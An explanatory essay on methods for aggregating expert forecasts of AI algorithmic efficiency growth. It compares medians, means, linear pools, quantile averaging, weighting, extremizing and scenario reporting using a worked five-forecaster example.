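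No single target can represent the whole field. OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero, a game-playing system that came a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed 8x less compute to reach the same level at Go, while efficiency in image classification was growing 1.7x a year. Organisers would learn more from several fixed targets, including the speedrun's medium track, which starts from a model nearly three times as large. That model still has only 350 million parameters, and METR warns that methods which work at this size may not help with models of 100 billion or more. A panel could build a good record on public runs and still be wrong about the largest models, whose developers seldom publish the compute they use.

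## Combining the forecasts

People who use a panel's forecasts often need a single number or range. Organisers can combine the forecasts in several ways, and the results can differ widely on a subject as disputed as algorithmic efficiency. The five invented forecasters from the variance example illustrate this. Their median yearly factors are 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 6x and 16x, and each has a bell-shaped distribution on the log₁₀ scale with a standard deviation of 0.20.

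### One number from five

The median is the middle answer, 3x. It suits a reader who wants a figure that half the panel thinks too low and half too high, and on past questions it has been much more accurate than a typical individual. It also resists mistakes, and would still be 3x if the forecaster with the highest answer had typed 160x instead of 16x. But it ignores how far away the other answers are, so it would also stay at 3x if the two forecasters with the highest answers had good reasons to expect 50x and 100x. In a panel this small, it also depends heavily on one person. If the middle forecaster changed her answer to 5x, the median would also become 5x.

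The arithmetic mean adds the n answers and divides by n:

(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

The arithmetic mean of the five yearly growth factors is 28.5/5, or 5.7x. This kind of mean suits quantities that add up, such as the total cost of several projects, but it works badly for growth factors because they multiply. The problem gets worse with time. Over four years the five forecasts compound to about 5x, 16x, 81x, 1,296x and 65,536x. Their arithmetic mean is about 13,400x, and the highest forecast accounts for 98% of it. That mean is equivalent to 10.8x a year, not 5.7x, so the result depends on whether the organisers average before or after compounding.

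The combined forecast also depends on whether the organisers average the efficiency gains or the compute required. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the organisers average the compute that each forecaster expects it to need in four years, they get 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a reduction of only 18x.

The geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes the nth root:

(g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)^(1/n)

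The geometric mean is the same as averaging the answers in OOM/year and converting back. It gives about 3.9x a year and 223x over four years, whether the organisers average first or compound first. It uses every answer without letting any single one dominate, whereas the 16x forecast dominates the four-year arithmetic mean. It is still less robust than the median. The typing error would raise the geometric mean from 3.9x to 6.1x and the arithmetic mean to 34.5x.

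### A range from five ranges

A single number hides the uncertainty, so organisers also combine whole distributions. The linear pool averages the probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is forecaster i's probability that growth will be x or less, the pooled probability is

F(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)]/n

Quantile averaging averages the values instead. If Qᵢ(p) is the value below which forecaster i puts probability p, the combined value is

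Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)]/n

The organisers get the group's 5% value, for example, by averaging the five people's 5% values. The summaries of the XPT efficiency forecasts instead took the median of the 5% values, the median of the 50% values and so on. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues use medians of quantiles for the headline figures and linear pools for charts that combine uncertainty with disagreement.

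The table shows the five forecasts combined by these rules on the log₁₀ scale. It also includes a trimmed pool, which discards the highest and lowest of the five probabilities at each value of x and averages the rest. Taylor and Meng describe trimming as a flexible way to control the spread of a combined forecast.

| Rule | Middle value | 90% interval | Chance of growth above 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
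| Median of each quantile | 3.0x | 1.4x to 6.4x | 0.4% |
| Quantile averaging | 3.9x | 1.8x to 8.2x | 2% |
| Trimmed pool | 3.2x | 1.2x to 9.8x | 5% |
| Linear pool | 3.3x | 1.0x to 22x | 20% |

The middle values are close together, but the chance of very fast growth varies by a factor of more than 40.

The intervals differ because the linear pool includes the disagreement between forecasters, which quantile averaging leaves out. The pool's variance is the average variance within each forecast plus the variance between the central forecasts, 0.04 + 0.136 in this example. Quantile averaging gives an interval centred on the average forecast and as wide as the average forecaster's own interval. It would have given the same interval if all five people had given a median of 3.9x with the same standard deviation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves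 that, in general, the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are and can't exceed the average of the individual variances.

Quantile averages also depend on the scale. If the organisers average the yearly factors instead of their logarithms, the 90% interval becomes 2.7x to 12x. The linear pool gives the same answer on either scale, because a forecaster's probability of growth above 10x a year is also her probability of growth above 1 OOM/year.

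Taking the median of each quantile discards even more. The five distributions have the same shape, so the 3x forecaster supplies the middle value at every percentile, and the group's interval is hers. When the widths differ, different people can supply the 5% and 95% values. The result describes how unsure a typical panelist is, which is useful, but readers may mistake it for the range the panel as a whole considers possible. The method has some theoretical support. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median of the experts' probabilities is better calibrated than the average if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. It also shows that taking this median is equivalent to combining quantiles under certain conditions.

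### Which interval to believe

The case for the linear pool is clearest when forecasters hold rival theories. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears from two experts, one of whom gives an event a 10% chance and the other 1%. If she can't tell which expert to trust, she should average the two probabilities and answer 5.5%. Averaging the log odds would give 3.2%. Similarly, if one forecaster expects efficiency gains to follow the pre-training trend and another expects AI to do most of the research soon, one of them may be roughly right and the other badly wrong, so the true rate may well be near one of their forecasts rather than halfway between.

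Quantile averaging makes more sense if the forecasters share a theory and their answers differ because of small errors of judgement. The average then cancels some of the errors, and the interval doesn't need to be widened to include them. A linear pool would be too wide even if every forecaster is well calibrated, because it adds their disagreement to ranges that were already wide enough.

One possible defence of the pool is that forecasters are often overconfident, so its extra width corrects their mistake. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested this with economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. Quantile averaging always gives the same mean as the pool and a lower variance. It did better both when the pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. They explain that the shape of the quantile-averaged distribution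 can make it the better forecast even when the pool is already overconfident. They conclude only that quantile averaging is a viable alternative.

Cooke, however, found evidence against quantile averaging. In 49 studies since 2006, 530 experts answered questions from their own fields whose answers were known, as well as the questions of interest. Cooke tested whether the known answers fell within each combined forecast's ranges about as often as they should. Quantile averaging gave much more precise forecasts than the equally weighted linear pool, but it failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. The linear pool failed at the 5% level in only two.

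These results are compatible if the two sets of experts disagreed to different degrees. In the recent survey of economists' growth forecasts, disagreement makes up 16% of the total variance, and leaving it out narrows the interval by about 8% if the distribution is normal. In the five-person example, disagreement makes up 77% of the variance, and leaving it out cuts the standard deviation by more than half. Forecasters of algorithmic efficiency probably disagree more than economists do about growth, so the linear pool is the safer choice.

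It may be impossible to tell from the forecasts alone whether quantile averaging will fail. Cooke compares two studies in which many of the experts' intervals didn't overlap. In one, the quantile average easily passed a test of how well it matched the true answers. In the other, an accurate forecast would have had about a two in ten billion chance of matching them at least as poorly as the quantile average did. The results differed because of where the true answers fell, which nobody could have known in advance.

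Quantile averaging is clearly better than a linear pool for one task, which is filling a gap between two forecasts by the same person. If a forecaster expects gains of 9x after two years and 81x after four, and thinks each year's growth will vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.20, her standard deviation is 0.28 for the two-year gain and 0.40 for the four-year gain. Averaging the quantiles gives a three-year forecast with a median of 27x and a standard deviation of 0.34, very close to the correct 0.35. A linear pool gives a standard deviation of 0.59, which implies that she is less sure about year three than about year four.

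### Giving better forecasters more weight

Organisers can also weight the forecasters by past accuracy:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Weighting forecasters by skill, with weights that add up to 1, should help if skill lasts and the organisers can measure it. In Cooke's studies, only 26% of the experts passed the accuracy test individually, so weighting could help a lot. The weighted pool had the best combined score for accuracy and precision in 40 of the 49 studies. That comparison overstates its advantage, however, because the studies used the same questions to set the weights and to score the pool.

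Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, selected the top 2% of forecasters in one season of a geopolitical tournament and examined their later performance. Small groups of these forecasters beat groups of ordinary participants about three times as large.

Too few questions about algorithmic efficiency have been resolved to weight forecasters by their track records. Weights based on four correlated AI benchmarks would mostly reward people for having been optimistic in the right year. The choice of weights also has a large effect on the combined forecast. Giving the 16x forecaster twice the weight of each of the others raises the geometric mean from 3.9x to 4.9x and the linear pool's probability of growth above 10x a year from 20% to 31%.

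Cooke's method suggests a way around the shortage. Organisers could ask panelists to estimate quantities that somebody has already measured but not published, such as the compute a particular training script needs to reach a given loss. The organisers could score these estimates immediately and weight the forecasters before any long-term question resolved. They would still have to assume that people who estimate existing results well also predict future ones well.

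### Making the combined forecast more extreme

When forecasters give probabilities for a yes-or-no event, the average is often too cautious. Some researchers therefore "extremize" it by moving it towards 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ/[pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the combined probability and a value of a above 1 makes it more extreme.

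One of their two reasons is that errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by only one percentage point but downwards by many, so the mean ends up too low. The median avoids this problem.

Their other reason applies to both. Each forecaster stays closer to 50% because she knows she is missing information, but the group as a whole has more information than she does. Suppose five people start from even odds, each finds an independent piece of evidence, and each answers 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Somebody who had all five pieces should multiply the five odds together, which gives 7.6 to 1, or 88%, but the average of the five forecasts is still 60%.

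Baron and colleagues fitted the exponent to forecasts of international events. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert, the best value was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For non-experts, the best values were higher, at 3.08 and 2.34, presumably because they thought they were missing more information. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that a similar rule with one parameter beat several widely used methods on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 people.

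But an exponent chosen after the answers are known may be overfitted to those questions. Sevilla raises this objection in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* and tests a factor that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had derived from theory, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. On 899 resolved Metaculus questions, this factor modestly improved accuracy, giving an average squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the plain mean.

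A more serious difficulty is deciding which probability to move away from. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue for the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any private evidence, rather than 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%.

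The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. In METR's pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Raising the odds to the power of 1.78 moves the forecast away from 50%, reducing it to about 8%. But if the experts had all started from a base rate of 5%, their answer was already a move upwards, and applying the same exponent to the odds relative to that base rate raises the forecast to 46%.

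A panel that forecasts growth rates has the same problem. Neyman and Roughgarden developed their method for numerical estimates, so it can be applied to the five forecasters, with the past rate as the shared starting point. The forecasters' average is 3.9x. If the past rate was 3x, the average is higher, and multiplying its distance from the past rate by 1.73 on a logarithmic scale gives 4.7x. If the past rate was 16x, the median estimate of catch-up progress, the average is much lower, and the same correction gives 1.4x.

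The correction also assumes that forecasters have different evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) shows that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If five people answer 60% because they have read the same paper, the group knows no more than any one of them, so the combined forecast should stay at 60%. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters share information, it can even be best to move the average back towards the starting point. Forecasters of algorithmic efficiency rely on the same few measurements, so organisers shouldn't extremize their answers unless results from resolved questions show that it helps.

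### How many opinions are there?

Overlapping information also limits the benefit of a large panel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging reduces noise only to the extent that forecasters' errors differ.

Suppose each of n forecasters has an error with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the error in their mean is

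(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/n. If ρ is above 0, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many people answer. The panel is therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table gives this number for the five invented forecasters and for panels as large as LEAP's 60 superforecasters and 339 experts.

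| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 60 people | 339 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 339 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, going from 60 people to 339 adds almost nothing.

The correlation could easily be higher than that. In the earlier example of forecasters who each slightly adjust a published figure of 3x, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.12 OOM/year and the individual adjustments have one of 0.05. The correlation is then 0.12²/(0.12² + 0.05²), or 0.85, and a hundred such forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

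Organisers can't detect a shared error from the spread of the answers, because it moves every forecast in the same direction. On average the observed variance between forecasters is σ²(1 − ρ), so their answers get closer together as the correlation between their errors, ρ, grows. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to compare the same people's errors on many resolved questions.

A cruder remedy is to ask panelists which estimate they started from, average the forecasts within each group that shares a source, and then average across groups. If the 1.5x, 2x and 3x forecasters all started from the same pre-training study, and the 6x and 16x forecasters used separate sources, the first three count as one forecast of 2.1x. The geometric mean of 2.1x, 6x and 16x is 5.8x, compared with 3.9x when all five forecasters count equally. This gives the first three too little weight if they also did independent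 work, so the best answer probably lies between the two figures.

Discussion has a similar effect. Suppose the five forecasters talk, and each moves halfway to the group's average on the logarithmic scale but stays just as uncertain. The variance between their forecasts falls by three quarters, and the linear pool's 90% interval shrinks from 1.0x–22x to 1.4x–11x. The narrower interval is justified if they moved because they exchanged evidence, but not if they deferred to the most confident speaker. Organisers should therefore keep the forecasts people made alone, as the XPT did, and publish the combined result from before and after the discussion.

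### When to leave the forecasts apart

Combining forecasts assumes that they answer the same question. Suppose one person counts only pre-training and expects efficiency to grow 3x a year. Another expects the same growth in pre-training but also counts gains from reasoning models, and answers 7.5x. Their geometric mean, 4.7x, answers neither question, and a linear pool would show them disagreeing even though they may expect exactly the same things to happen. The organisers should convert the answers to one definition if the rationales allow it, or else report two results.

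Pooling can also mislead when everyone answers the same question but opinion divides between two futures. Suppose a panel gives a 60% chance that AI will add little to the pace of research and efficiency will grow about 2x a year, and a 40% chance that AI will add a lot and efficiency will grow about 10x a year. The weighted average on the logarithmic scale is 3.8x. If the standard deviation within each scenario is 0.15 in base-10 log units, there is only an 8% chance that growth will be between 3x and 5x, so a planner who prepares for 3.8x is preparing for an outcome the panel considers unlikely.

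The organisers can report the two scenarios separately:

| Scenario | Weight | Yearly growth (90% interval) | Gain over four years at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds little to the pace of research | 60% | 2x (1.1x to 3.5x) | 16x |
| AI adds a lot | 40% | 10x (5.7x to 18x) | 10,000x |

To fill in such a table, they should ask every panelist for the probability of each scenario and a growth forecast in each. Sorting panelists into a "slow" and a "fast" camp by their overall forecasts would not work, because someone who answers 4x may be unsure which scenario will happen. They should also define the scenarios by something other than the growth rate, such as how much research AI completes without help. Otherwise the forecasts within each scenario would follow from its definition.

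The weights should be the means of the panelists' probabilities rather than the medians. Murphy and colleagues use means for LEAP's scenario questions so that the totals stay at 100%. If three panelists give three scenarios probabilities of 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/20/70, the medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 70%.

Readers can still calculate the pooled probability of any outcome by multiplying its probability in each scenario by that scenario's weight and adding the results. They can also update the weights when news arrives, which a single interval doesn't let them do. For example, if AI passes a test that it was three times as likely to pass in the fast scenario as in the slow one, the odds of fast to slow triple from 2:3 to 2:1, and the fast scenario's weight rises from 40% to 67%.

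Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to identify scenarios worth preparing for rather than to produce one estimate to plan around. They suggest agreeing in advance on the observations that would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

### Two planners, one panel

Sarma and colleagues also point out that two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably make different decisions. They may need different parts of the forecast too.

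Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a regulator worries that this will fall below a legal threshold of 10²⁵ within a year. This will happen if efficiency grows at least 10x. Preparing for it costs $1 million, and being caught unprepared would cost $10 million, so she should prepare if the chance of such growth is above 10%. The linear pool of the five forecasters gives 20%, so she should prepare if she uses it. She should not if she uses quantile averaging, which gives 2%, or the median of each quantile, which gives 0.4%.

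The regulator should use the linear pool, because her decision depends on the chance that the fastest forecasters are right, and the other rules largely remove that chance. The 16x forecaster contributes 17 of the pool's 20 percentage points, and without him the figure would be about 3%, so she has to decide how far to trust him. She can doubt him a good deal and still prepare, because preparing is worthwhile as long as she gives him a weight of at least 8% and weights the other four equally.

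Suppose a laboratory's finance director has to set aside compute to train a model with the same capability four years from now. If budgeting one FLOP too many is as bad as budgeting one too few, she should use the median forecast. The panel's median of 3x a year compounds to 81x over four years, so she should budget about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If she used the arithmetic mean of the four-year gains, 13,400x, she would budget only 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the model would need even if efficiency grew 6x a year.

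A shortfall may cost more than a surplus, because the laboratory would have to rent chips at short notice or delay the run. If each missing FLOP costs three times as much as each spare one, the laboratory should choose a compute budget with a 75% chance of being enough. It should therefore plan for the 25th percentile of efficiency growth, which is 1.8x a year in the linear pool. If that rate stays constant, the budget is about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the figure based on the median.
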